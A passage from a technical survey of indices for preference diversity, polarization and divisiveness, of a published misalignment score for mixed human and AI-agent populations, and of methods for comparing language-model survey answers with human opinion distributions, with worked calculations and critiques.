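Suppose 100 people are evenly split between *abc* and *cba*. Moving the second group to *abc* takes 150 swaps, three for each of its 50 members, and lowers the score from 1 to 0. Support independence and neutrality imply that every swap changes the score by the same amount, which must be 1/150. Since a series of swaps can turn a unanimous population into any other population, this amount determines every other score.

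Of the four axioms, support independence is the most open to question. It gives a change from 51–49 to 52–48 the same weight as a change from 98–2 to 99–1, and it ignores what the person who swaps thinks about the other options. Together, the four axioms imply that the All six orders population is as polarized as possible.

Researchers have disagreed about what to call this quantity. *Measuring the cohesiveness of preferences* (2013) studies the same calculation, reversed so that unanimity scores highest, while others have used it to measure diversity. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* argues that it measures only disagreement, not diversity or polarization. That seems right, since the score doesn't depend on whether the people who disagree form camps.

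*Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (Can, Ozkes and Storcken, 2017) allows some pairs of answers to count more than others. Unequal weights would make sense if one pair differed in safety and another only in wording. But if the two populations both split evenly on every pair, no choice of weights can distinguish them.

### Three ideas of diversity

*Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group* (Hashemi and Endriss, 2014) compares three ways to measure diversity. The first counts the distinct rankings people hold, the second adds up the distances between their rankings, and the third adds up the distances from their rankings to a compromise ranking.

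Counting distinct rankings does separate the example populations, which contain two and six. But a ranking held by one person counts as much as one held by half the population. Hashemi and Endriss prove that counting is the only method that satisfies three conditions: the score depends only on which rankings occur, any disagreement scores above unanimity, and if two populations both lack a ranking, adding a person with that ranking to each never changes which is more diverse. They see this result partly as a reason to doubt the conditions, because counting did poorly in their experiments.

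Those experiments used a million groups of 50 people ranking five options, drawn once at random and once from the real course preferences of students in Kraków. The count took only 22 different values on the random data, while the sum of swap distances took 660. It was also the worst of four indices at showing that the students' rankings were less diverse than random ones.

As the sum of swap distances rose in the random data, there were more Condorcet cycles, in which majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Different voting rules also agreed less often on the winner. The sum can therefore help predict how hard a collective decision will be, even though it does not distinguish the two example populations, since it is 27 for six people in either one.

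A different distance measure, Spearman's footrule, breaks the tie. It adds up how many places each option moves between two rankings. The average footrule distance is 2 in Opposed rankings and 2.67 in All six orders, so the second population is more diverse by this measure.

*Preference diversity orderings* (Karpov, 2016) keeps the swap distance but combines the distances differently. Suppose two people in a group of three hold *abc* and the third holds *cba*, while the members of another group hold *abc*, *acb* and *bca*. In both groups, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *a* beats *c* by two to one, but the first group contains two different rankings and the second contains three. Karpov uses a geometric mean, which is lowered by pairs of people with identical rankings, and gets 1.31 for the first group and 1.36 for the second. For six people, the same index gives 1.12 in Opposed rankings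 and 1.18 in All six orders. It correctly scores All six orders as more diverse, but the gap is small, and a higher score doesn't mean that a population has split into camps.

### Replacing one representative ranking with two

To detect camps, *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* compares how well one ranking and two rankings can represent the population. It first finds the single ranking with the smallest total swap distance to people's rankings. It then finds the pair of rankings that minimizes this total when each person's distance is measured to the nearer of the two. If the population consists of two camps, adding the second ranking should greatly reduce the total distance.

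In both example populations, any single ranking is an average of 1.5 swaps away from people's rankings. With two representatives, the average distance in Opposed rankings falls to 0, because *abc* and *cba* each match one camp exactly. In All six orders, the best pair is also a ranking and its reverse. A third of the people match one of the two exactly and everyone else is one swap from the nearer one, so the average distance is 0.67.

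If κ₁ and κ₂ are the total distances with one and two representatives and *n* is the number of people, the polarization index is

*P* = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (*n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2)

The diversity index sums κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 and so on, up to *n* representatives, and divides the total by *n* times the largest possible swap distance. The terms soon fall to zero if the population holds only a few views, and stay positive for longer if it holds many.

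| Measure | Opposed rankings | All six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise index of Can and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance to one representative | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average distance to the nearer of two | 0 | 0.67 |
| Polarization, *P* | 1 | 0.56 |
| Diversity | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Esteban–Ray index (α = 1, swap distance) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A population divided equally among all six orders of three options still gets a fairly high polarization score, *P*, because there are so few options. Every ranking has its reverse in the population, and nobody is far from one of two opposite rankings. When all orders are equally common, *P* drops to 0.23 with eight options and 0.02 with 500. The diversity index has the opposite problem, since its value for such a population keeps growing with the number of options. The researchers say it needs a better normalization.

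The Esteban–Ray index separates the populations even more clearly, but it groups people only if their rankings are identical. Eight options allow 40,320 rankings, so few people will hold the same one. Representative rankings avoid this problem because people can share one without matching it exactly.

The researchers tested their indices on 292 mostly artificial elections, each with eight candidates and 96 voters. Each index rose as an election came closer to the matching extreme case (unanimity, two opposed camps, or an approximation of all possible orders), with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. This is partly because the researchers built the indices around these cases, but it does show that the indices behave sensibly between the extremes.

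The drawback is computing time. A pairwise index requires only counting, but finding the best single representative is NP-hard even for four voters, which means that no known method is fast for every large set of options. The researchers therefore look for representatives only among the rankings that people submitted and improve the choice by trial and error. The best guarantee they give for a fast method is that the total distance is at most 5.4 times the minimum. Because *P* subtracts one approximate distance from another, a guarantee this loose does little to limit the error in *P*.

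Part of the problem is easy with yes-or-no ballots, because the single ballot that best represents the voters includes every candidate that at least half of them approve, and a researcher can find it one candidate at a time. Faliszewski and colleagues use this ballot to measure agreement, then divide the voters into two like-minded groups and measure how much agreement improves. With 60 voters and 60 candidates, two parties that each approve only their own half of the candidates score 1 on all three polarization indices the researchers tested. Voters who approve each candidate by a coin flip score between 0.05 and 0.18.

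### Finding the options that divide people

A score for the whole population doesn't show which options people are divided over. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, give each option its own score. To find the divisiveness of *a*, take another option *b* and split the population into those who prefer *a* to *b* and those who prefer *b* to *a*. Then compare how highly the two groups rank *a* overall, and repeat for every other option:

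divisiveness of *a* = average over *b* of (4*p*ₐᵦ*p*ᵦₐ)ᵅ × |*s*₁(*a*) − *s*₂(*a*)|

Here *s*₁(*a*) and *s*₂(*a*) are the average shares of the other options that members of the first and second groups rank below *a*. The exponent α, from 0 to 1, sets how much group sizes matter.

In Opposed rankings, *a* and *c* score 1, and *b* scores 0 because everyone ranks it second. In All six orders, each option scores 0.67 when the six rankings are counted directly, although Colley and colleagues' general formula for such populations would give 0.5. The scores identify *b* as a possible compromise in the first population, which the pairwise index and *P* do not.

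When groups are unequal, α can change which option scores as most divisive. In one of the paper's examples, nine of ten people rank an option first out of six and the tenth ranks it last. At α = 0 this option gets the maximum score of 1, while an option that half the people rank second and half rank fifth scores 0.49. At α = 1 the second option scores higher, 0.41 to 0.36. A low α is better for finding strong minority objections, and a high α is better for finding even splits.

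Divisiveness is quick to calculate, but it needs nearly complete rankings. In simulations with 100 people and more than about ten options, randomly deleting 10 to 20 per cent of the comparisons lowered the rank correlation with the complete results to below 0.5. This would be a serious problem for an AI dataset in which each rater compares only a few of many answers.

Fake participants can also distort the scores. Colley and colleagues added fake rankings that alternately put a chosen option first and last, and kept the other options in the population's overall order. With eight options and random preferences, adding about 35 per cent more participants made the least divisive option the most divisive. They think so many fakes would be hard to hide in a large survey, though a cleverer method might need fewer.

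### What pooled comparisons leave out

Suppose a dataset records the result of each comparison, such as *a* being preferred to *b*, but not which comparisons came from the same person. It then contains only a tally for each pair. Opposed rankings and All six orders have the same tallies, so no index or statistical method can distinguish them using this dataset, however many raters it includes.

Linking two comparisons by the same person is enough to distinguish Opposed rankings from All six orders. In Opposed rankings, everyone who prefers *a* to *b* also prefers *b* to *c*, while in All six orders only a third of those who prefer *a* to *b* do. An anonymous code for each rater is sufficient, but each rater has to make more than one comparison involving the same answers. Recording raters' countries instead would help only if the camps correlated with country.

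The missing link matters for training. A reward model learns from comparisons to give each answer a score, which developers then use to train the main model. If it learns one score per answer from these tallies, it will give *a*, *b* and *c* equal scores in both populations. But if a developer could offer two versions of the model, they could match everyone's ranking exactly in Opposed rankings, while in All six orders two-thirds of the users would still disagree with the nearer version about one pair.

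*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses social choice theory to analyse how preference training affects the representation of different views. To restore proportional representation, it proposes entropy regularization, which rewards a model for varied output during training. No such method can always achieve this from pooled tallies alone. In All six orders, each answer is the favourite of a third of the population, while in Opposed rankings *b* is nobody's favourite. The pooled tallies are the same for both populations, so a method that uses only the tallies can't give answers in proportion to people's first choices in both.

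## A misalignment score for humans and AI agents

Kierans and colleagues published their misalignment score at the AI conference AAAI in April 2025. It applies to any mixture of people and AI agents. The score measures the chance that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals, scaled down when they don't care much about the matter. Most of the mathematics comes from an earlier measure of public controversy.

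### The contention model

Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan (2017), in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, wanted to explain how climate change can be controversial when scientists insist that there is no controversy. Their explanation is that a topic is controversial only within some population. They define contention as the probability that two randomly drawn members of a population hold conflicting stances. If there are *k* stances, each in conflict with all the others, and *p*ᵢ is the share of people who hold stance *i*, then

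contention = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (sum of 2*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ over all pairs of different stances)

The factor in front makes the maximum score 1 for any number of stances. With two stances, the formula becomes 4*p*₁*p*₂. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) uses this version to audit answers on American political issues from Delphi, an AI system for moral judgments. If everyone takes one stance or the other, the score equals the Reynal-Querol index.

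*Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) compares American scientists with the American public. It reports that 98 per cent of the scientists said that humans have evolved over time, while 31 per cent of the public said that humans have always existed in their present form. If everyone else in each group took the opposite view, contention over evolution was about 0.08 among scientists and 0.86 among the public.

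People can also have no stance, in which case they conflict with no one. Contention between the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election was 0.89 among voters. It fell to 0.31 when Dori-Hacohen and colleagues included the 41 per cent of eligible voters who did not vote. The drop is large because two people can conflict only if both voted, and the chance of that is 0.59², or about 0.35.

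In an online poll, a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold had a contention of 0.88, close to that of the election. Jang and colleagues therefore added a separate measure, importance, which is the share of the population that a topic affects. They tested the model by ranking Wikipedia articles and checking the rankings against lists of articles that people had already labelled controversial. Contention alone ranked a controversial article above an uncontroversial one 64.9 per cent of the time, and contention multiplied by importance did so 66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results show weak predictive power, though the test could have found none.

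### From stances to goals

Kierans and colleagues replace people with agents, topics with problem areas and stances with goals. A problem area is a domain, such as grocery shopping, in which agents' goals may conflict. Each agent holds at most one goal per area. Each pair of goals has a conflict value *c*, the probability that the two are incompatible. It is 0 for fully compatible goals and 1 for mutually exclusive ones. A goal never conflicts with itself, and an agent without a goal conflicts with no other agent.

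Within one problem area, the basic score is

*M* = average of *c* over all pairs of different agents

If every goal excludes every other, only the number of agents behind each goal matters. With *n* agents in total, of whom *n*₉ hold goal *g* and *n*ₕ hold goal *h*,

*M* = (sum of 2*n*₉*n*ₕ over all pairs of different goals) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Each agent also gives each area a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how important the area is to it. The full formula multiplies a pair's conflict by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights:

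*M* = average of *c* × √(*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ) over all pairs of different agents

The overall score is the plain average of *M* over all problem areas.

Kierans and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly because it lowers the score when one agent cares a lot and the other hardly at all. Once the weights are below 1, however, the score is no longer a probability. Two equal camps with mutually exclusive goals score about 0.50 if everyone's weight is 1 and 0.25 if everyone's weight is 0.5, although the chance of drawing two opponents is the same in both cases.

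The weights also have to mean the same thing for every agent. An agent's weights can add up to more than 1, so an agent that reports a weight of 1 for every area has more influence on the score than one that sets priorities. Kierans and colleagues tried making each agent's weights add up to a fixed total but found that scores then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities.

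### An old index with a small correction

With exclusive goals and full weights, the score is fractionalization with a correction for small populations. In terms of group shares, the formula is

*M* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²)

With graded conflict and full weights, the conflict value serves as the distance, and the score is the Greenberg index times *n*/(*n* − 1). This correction arises because the score never pairs an agent with itself. The contention model and Kierans and colleagues' own 2022 workshop paper both allowed the same member to be drawn twice, so they had no such correction.

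| Test population | All different goals exclusive | Conflict equal to distance |
|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Two extreme camps | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Two moderate camps | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Ten-way spread | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The 2025 paper cites none of the research on fractionalization or polarization. The workshop paper notes that the score resembles entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory that also peaks when all groups are the same size. The score shares the known weaknesses of the two older indices, such as rising when a camp splits into factions.

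### Simulations and the ceiling

Kierans and colleagues explored the formula with five sets of simulations. In the first, every area had three exclusive goals, which the program assigned to agents at random. Scores varied widely in small populations but settled near 0.67 as the number of agents grew, regardless of the number of areas. In the second, scores rose with the number of goals, approaching (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* goals, which is the fractionalization of *k* equal groups.

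They interpret the first result as a sign that misalignment becomes more predictable in larger populations. This follows from assigning goals at random. Any two agents receive different goals with probability (*k* − 1)/*k* regardless of population size, so as the population grows, the average score over many runs stays the same and only the variation around it shrinks. Real agents may copy their goals from one another or from a shared developer, in which case adding more agents needn't make the score settle at this value.

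Another simulation, with 1,000 agents distributed by hand, confirmed that the score peaks when all goals have equal support. The remaining two simulations varied the weights and the conflict values. With two goals in an area, lowering one camp's weight to zero removed all misalignment there. With four equal camps, doing so would only halve the area's score, from 0.75 to about 0.38, because the other three camps still oppose one another. When weights were drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75, scores were about half those at full weight, so two equal camps in total conflict would score only about 0.24.

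The paper calls (*k* − 1)/*k* an upper bound on the score of an evenly divided population, but its own formula gives higher values. For *n* agents spread evenly over *k* goals, the score is

*n*(*k* − 1) / (*k*(*n* − 1))

The maximum score approaches (*k* − 1)/*k* from above as the population grows. Two agents with opposite goals score 1, two camps of 50 score 0.505, and two camps of 5,000 score 0.50005. The ceiling of (*k* − 1)/*k* is therefore accurate for large populations. However, a score of 0.50 means an even split among thousands of agents but only moderate conflict between two.

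The contention model's extra factor would raise the maximum for large populations to 1. The workshop paper mentions this option but suggests that a maximum below 1 may be desirable, since a population with several incompatible goals can never be fully aligned. That explains why such a population can't score 0, but not why the maximum should be below 1. A better reason for keeping the maximum below 1 is that random pairs clash more often when there are ten mutually exclusive goals than when there are two, and dividing by the maximum would hide this difference.

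### A shop and a self-driving car

The first of two worked examples involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the recommender maximizes the value of the basket. These goals hardly conflict, because suggesting familiar items suits all three. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to move stock and the recommender has the same goal as before.

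The customer's weights are 0.8 for food and 0.6 for household goods, the retailer's are 0.9 and 0.7, and the recommender's are both 1. The household score for the customer and the recommender is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1) = 0.70.

| Pair | Food: conflict | Food: weighted | Household: conflict | Household: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
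| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The overall score is the average of 0.09 and 0.42, or 0.26. The two separate scores are more useful because they show that household goods are the area to fix. The scores for individual pairs are more informative still, since the pair of the customer and the recommender accounts for more than half of the household score.

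The second case comes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and involves an autonomous vehicle that suddenly encounters a pedestrian. It has eight problem areas, one for each event that the simulator penalizes. The vehicle's weights come from those penalties, and Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's weights. The scores below assume that the two conflict fully in every area.

| Event to avoid | Vehicle's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Score |
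|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at the wrong speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.21 |

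A conflict over whether the pedestrian is hit scores 0.70 on its own but only 0.21 when averaged with seven areas that the pedestrian cares little about. Kierans and colleagues noticed that low weights kept the overall score low even in full conflict, and they confirmed this by rerunning the case with maximum weights. They defend the plain average, arguing that the weights already account for importance. But an area with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the total and still increases the number of areas the total is divided by. A researcher who listed only the three kinds of collision would report 0.39 instead of 0.21.

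Their treatment of mixed feelings has the same side effect. Someone may want a cookie and also want to eat less sugar, which violates the rule of one goal per area. The suggested solution is to split the area into "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie". This solves the problem for that person, but it adds an area, which can change everyone's overall score.

The vehicle case also depends on how the researcher words the goals. Both agents want to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and by definition a goal can't conflict with itself, so the score in every area should be 0. Kierans and colleagues get a positive score by assuming that the agents may disagree about how to avoid the accident, for instance by braking or swerving. This assumption is sensible, but it means the goals in the calculation differ from the ones in their table.

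The wording of goals matters even more when agents compete for scarce goods. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) discusses agents that compete for appointment slots on behalf of their users. If 100 agents all want the last slot, a researcher could get a score of 0 by recording one shared goal, "get the last slot", or a score of 1 by recording 100 goals of the form "get the last slot for this user".

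### Where the score works well

The best argument for the score is that it makes people specify what they mean by alignment, since calculating it requires naming the agents, the problem areas and the goals. In an article republished by Stuff, Kierans contrasts this with treating alignment as all-or-nothing, and gives the example of a recommender system that serves a retailer's goal of selling more but works against a customer's goal of living within his means. The score can also describe political opponents who agree on a single policy.

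Like fractionalization, the formula suits settings in which agents meet in random pairs. If the conflict values are accurate, the unweighted score is the proportion of meetings in which the two agents' goals are incompatible. The score doesn't require goals to lie on a scale, and it takes so little computation that all the simulations ran on a laptop.

The inputs are much harder to obtain. Kierans suggests surveys for people's goals but acknowledges that researchers can't yet reliably learn the goals of AI agents. The researchers chose the conflict values themselves in both worked cases, so the scores of 0.09 and 0.42 only illustrate the method. Unlike the contention model, the misalignment score has not been tested against an independent outcome. Researchers could test whether populations with higher scores have more complaints or failed negotiations.

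### Copies of an AI agent

Kierans and colleagues hope that policymakers will use such scores, for example by requiring new AI models to reach certain alignment scores in some problem areas. A score used this way should not improve when things get worse. The following calculations apply the formula for exclusive goals, with every weight set to 1, to 99 humans who share a goal and an AI agent that opposes it.

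| Population | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 99 humans, 1 AI agent | 2 × 99 × 1 / (100 × 99) | 0.02 |
| 99 humans, 99 copies of the agent | 2 × 99 × 99 / (198 × 197) | 0.50 |
| 99 humans, 9,900 copies of the agent | 2 × 99 × 9,900 / (9,999 × 9,998) | 0.02 |

The first rise makes sense, because an agent that runs as 99 copies can get in the way of many more people. But the score falls back to 0.02 when the copies outnumber the humans by a hundred to one, because almost every random pair then consists of two copies that agree. A regulator who saw only the score could not distinguish a population with one dissenting machine from one in which humans have become a tiny minority. A developer could also meet a threshold by running more copies.

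Adding copies of the humans also lowers the score. The household case above, with one customer, one retailer and one recommender, scores 0.42. With 98 identical customers it scores 0.02, although each customer still has the same conflict with the recommender. Adding 100 agents without any goal to the Two extreme camps case also lowers its score, from 0.51 to 0.13.

Someone could object that 99 copies of a program are one agent. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) considers what makes AI agents distinct and notes that they can't be held separately accountable for their outputs, especially when several answer to the same authority. Counting all the copies as one agent would keep the score at 0.02 throughout. That would prevent manipulation, but the score would no longer reflect whether an opponent can be in one place or 9,900.

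### Humans against AI agents

The score does not depend on which agents are human. If 100 humans hold one goal and 100 AI agents hold the opposite goal, the score is 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199), or about 0.50. The score is the same if 50 humans and 50 AI agents hold each goal, because each goal still has 100 supporters.

In the first population, every human is opposed to every AI agent. In the second, the conflict is an ordinary disagreement among humans, each of whom has as many AI agents on their side as against them. Anyone worried about losing control of AI would want to know which population they were in. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues had already observed that two populations can each be united and yet be highly contentious when pooled. The single misalignment score doesn't distinguish the two cases here, but the model also allows researchers to score the humans and the AI agents separately,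 which would show the difference.

### Power, direction and indifference

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power and hierarchy among agents, treats conflict as symmetric, describes one moment in time, and doesn't count goals that help one another. They keep the equal chance of selection because they see the model's practical value as "aligning AI more fairly".

Equal selection is a reasonable principle for deciding whose goals should count, but it is less suitable for estimating how much harm a conflict could do. An AI agent that opposes 99 humans adds 0.02 to the score whether it plays background music or runs the electricity grid. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* warns that the agents of well-resourced users might monopolize scarce slots or bidding opportunities, and the score would give such an agent no more weight than one that never wins. Fairness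 could be a reason to measure this imbalance, but weighting agents by power would let a powerful minority's goals dominate the score.

Treating conflict as symmetric is a problem when one agent can frustrate another without being frustrated in return. A recommender may ruin a customer's attempt to save money, while one thrifty customer barely affects the recommender's total sales. One answer in *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a 2021 discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes a one-way measure for simple games. It rates player B's choice on a scale from the worst to the best that B could have done for player A, so B can be well aligned with A even when A is badly aligned with B.

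Because the score uses a geometric mean, a vehicle that puts less weight on whether it hits pedestrians counts as less misaligned with them, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. If the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the score for that area falls from 0.70 to 0.22, and at a weight of zero the score is 0. Kierans and colleagues treat an agent with zero weight as having no goal, and therefore as conflicting with nobody. Indifference is often harmless between people who leave each other alone, but a car that is indifferent to pedestrians is dangerous. A researcher could avoid the problem by giving the vehicle another goal, such as arriving on time, with a high weight and a high conflict value, but would have to recognize the danger before calculating the score.

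*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* separates misalignment into problems of objectives, of information and of whose interests count. An AI system can have the right objective and still fail its users because nobody can observe or verify what it is doing. The misalignment score doesn't account for information problems, so such a system would score 0.

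### Other measures from 2025 and 2026

Kierans writes in the article that the team's next project is to align AI with experts in moral philosophy. This would change whose goals count but not the formula. Other researchers have proposed different measures for groups of agents.

*Beyond Alignment* uses almost the same calculation but treats a high score as good. It prompts five AI agents to answer 223 survey questions as typical members of five cultures, and measures diversity as the average distance between two agents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The most diverse of 18 systems scored 36.12, compared with 44.07 for the most common human answers in those cultures. Whether an average distance is too high or too low depends on what the agents are for. The same distance may be a conflict to resolve if they share a budget, but a success if each is supposed to represent a different public.

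Across the 18 systems, diversity correlated at −0.12 with alignment to the human reference groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so the data can't rule out a moderate relation in either direction. To avoid counting redundant pairs, the study offers a second version that averages only the distances in the shortest network linking all the agents. This doesn't solve the copying problem, because each copy adds a link of length zero to the average. For the 99 humans and their AI opponent, the result falls from 0.010 with one AI agent to 0.005 with 99 copies and 0.0001 with 9,900.

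*Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) applies the Esteban–Ray index, with α = 1.6, to 50 simulated agents. The index is meant to detect camps, but the study treats each agent as a separate group with a share of 1/50. The identification term is then the same for every agent, and the index becomes the Greenberg index multiplied by 50⁻¹·⁶, or about 0.002. It therefore ranks populations of 50 agents exactly as average distance does. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for camps by sorting agents into clusters with similar values. It then reports how accurately each cluster's values predict its members' preferences and how far apart the clusters are. These measures roughly correspond to cohesion within groups and distance between them, and reporting them separately preserves information that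 a single score would lose.

An average can also hide a single serious conflict. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, sets a stricter standard, under which every pair of humans and AI agents must, with high probability, agree within a small tolerance on every objective. A population of 99 humans and one AI agent that disagrees with them fails this test, and having 99 or 9,900 copies of the agent doesn't change the result. However, the test doesn't show whether a failing population is close to passing. It also measures something different, because Nayebi's agents cooperate to estimate the same quantities and settle their differences by exchanging messages. Even so, the number of messages they need can grow in proportion to the number of possible states of a task, which is often enormous. The model doesn't cover agents that understand each other perfectly but want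 opposite things.

Agents can also agree completely on something they wouldn't have chosen alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies populations of identical AI agents that repeatedly choose between two opinions after seeing what the others think. It calls a population collectively misaligned when interaction pulls it away from its natural behaviour. With 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B model, this happened for some pairs of opinions but not for the choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels. If conformity led every agent to the same opinion, the population would have a misalignment score of 0 on Kierans and colleagues' measure, because none of its members would disagree.

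*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures incentives instead of stated goals. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them would do better if they cooperated. The self-interest level is the largest share of its own rewards that each agent can keep, while exchanging the rest with the others, and still have a reason to cooperate. A high level means that agents need only a little concern for others to cooperate. This measure covers the mutual gains that the misalignment score leaves out, so it can distinguish between two populations with equally conflicting goals if one of them could easily make a deal. Calculating it requires knowing what every agent gains from every outcome, or training simulated agents to find out, which is far more than the list of goals and conflict values needed for the misalignment score.

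## Comparing language models with human populations

Researchers can't yet reliably learn the goals of AI agents, so they often instead give a language model a survey that people have already answered and compare the two sets of answers.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls, a dataset they called OpinionQA, to nine models. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of Americans who chose it. Because survey answers have an order, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale. Suppose everyone surveyed answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is 0.33 away, and one that always answers "not at all" is 1 away. Total variation distance, the share of answers that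 would have to change, is 1 in both cases. By the Wasserstein measure, all 60 demographic groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. It compared a model's answers with each country's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how well one could guess from a single answer whether it came from the model or the country. This distance ignores the order of the answers, so it treats a neighbouring answer as no closer than the opposite one. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. *Effects of Answer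 Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both the Jensen–Shannon distance and one that takes order into account, which shows whether a result depends on treating the answers as ordered.

### Matching a population or agreeing with its members

Suppose 60 per cent of users want an AI agent to ask before it spends their money and 40 per cent don't. If a model always gives the majority answer, its answer differs from a random user's 40 per cent of the time. If it gives each answer as often as users do, its answer differs from a random user's 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the time, even though its distribution of answers matches theirs exactly.

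| Model | Disagrees with a random user | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 40% | 0.40 |
| Matches the 60–40 split | 48% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.10 |
| Always gives the minority answer | 60% | 0.60 |

When users split 60–40 between two answers, a model that gives the majority answer with probability *q* disagrees with a random user with probability 0.6 − 0.2*q*. This is lowest when *q* is 1, so a model that moves from always giving the majority answer towards matching the split agrees with users less often. A model that matches the split (*q* = 0.6) disagrees with a random user 48 per cent of the time. This equals the population's fractionalization, the probability that two random users disagree with each other.

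A model used to simulate an opinion poll needs to match the split of opinion in the population. Matching that split matters much less for an assistant that serves individual users. Suppose 60 per cent of users want to be asked for permission. An assistant that asks a random 60 per cent matches the distribution perfectly, but it bothers many people who don't want to be asked and fails to ask many who do. The distance between two distributions doesn't measure whether each user gets the behaviour they want.

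The conflict between predicting individual answers and matching the population's distribution also appears in real data. *AlignSurvey* (2025) tested models on three surveys. On one, GPT-4o predicted 46.6 per cent of individual answers correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42.1 per cent, but Claude's answers were closer to the population's distribution (a Wasserstein distance of 1.78 against 2.13). On the other two surveys, whichever of these two models was more accurate on individual answers was again further from the population's distribution, though on one of them this was no longer true when the prompts included examples. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models predicted individual answers less accurately than statistical models trained for the task, but reproduced the spread of answers more realistically.

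A study that looks only at the most common answers can mistake a model that matches a group's most common answers for one that reproduces the group's range of answers. One of the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues studied usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. They point out that a comparison of top answers would have rated the model highly representative of Democrats, although the model left out the disagreement among them.

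### Do models reproduce a group's spread of answers?

Researchers can get a distribution of answers from a model by reading the probability it gives to each answer, collecting many separate answers, or asking it what percentage of a group would choose each option. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that compared all three methods. Models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when they answered as members of the group.

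Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured this gap with the World Values Survey in *Speak vs. Know*. They asked three models to answer as a typical member of a country's population, and also to state the percentage of that population who would give each answer. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37 per cent of questions. On a Wasserstein-based scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human distribution, the stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and the answer probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. The main difference was in spread. Entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally common, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the answer probabilities.

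A model can also get a high Wasserstein score while knowing little about a population. When Liu and colleagues didn't name a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match, out of 66 countries and regions, to the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its guesses evenly will resemble them. A score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because, on a five-point question, an even spread scores at least 0.5 against any population. Even if everyone chose an answer at one end, the average distance would be only half the scale.

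Liu and colleagues propose mixing a model's stated percentages with its answer probabilities. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture had the same top answer as the answer probabilities on 95.6 per cent of questions, compared with 71.6 per cent for the stated percentages alone. But it was further from the human answers, with a total variation distance of 33.8 per cent, up from 28.8 per cent for the stated percentages. Mixing may help researchers who simulate surveys, but it doesn't change the model, so users still get answers from the original, much narrower distribution.

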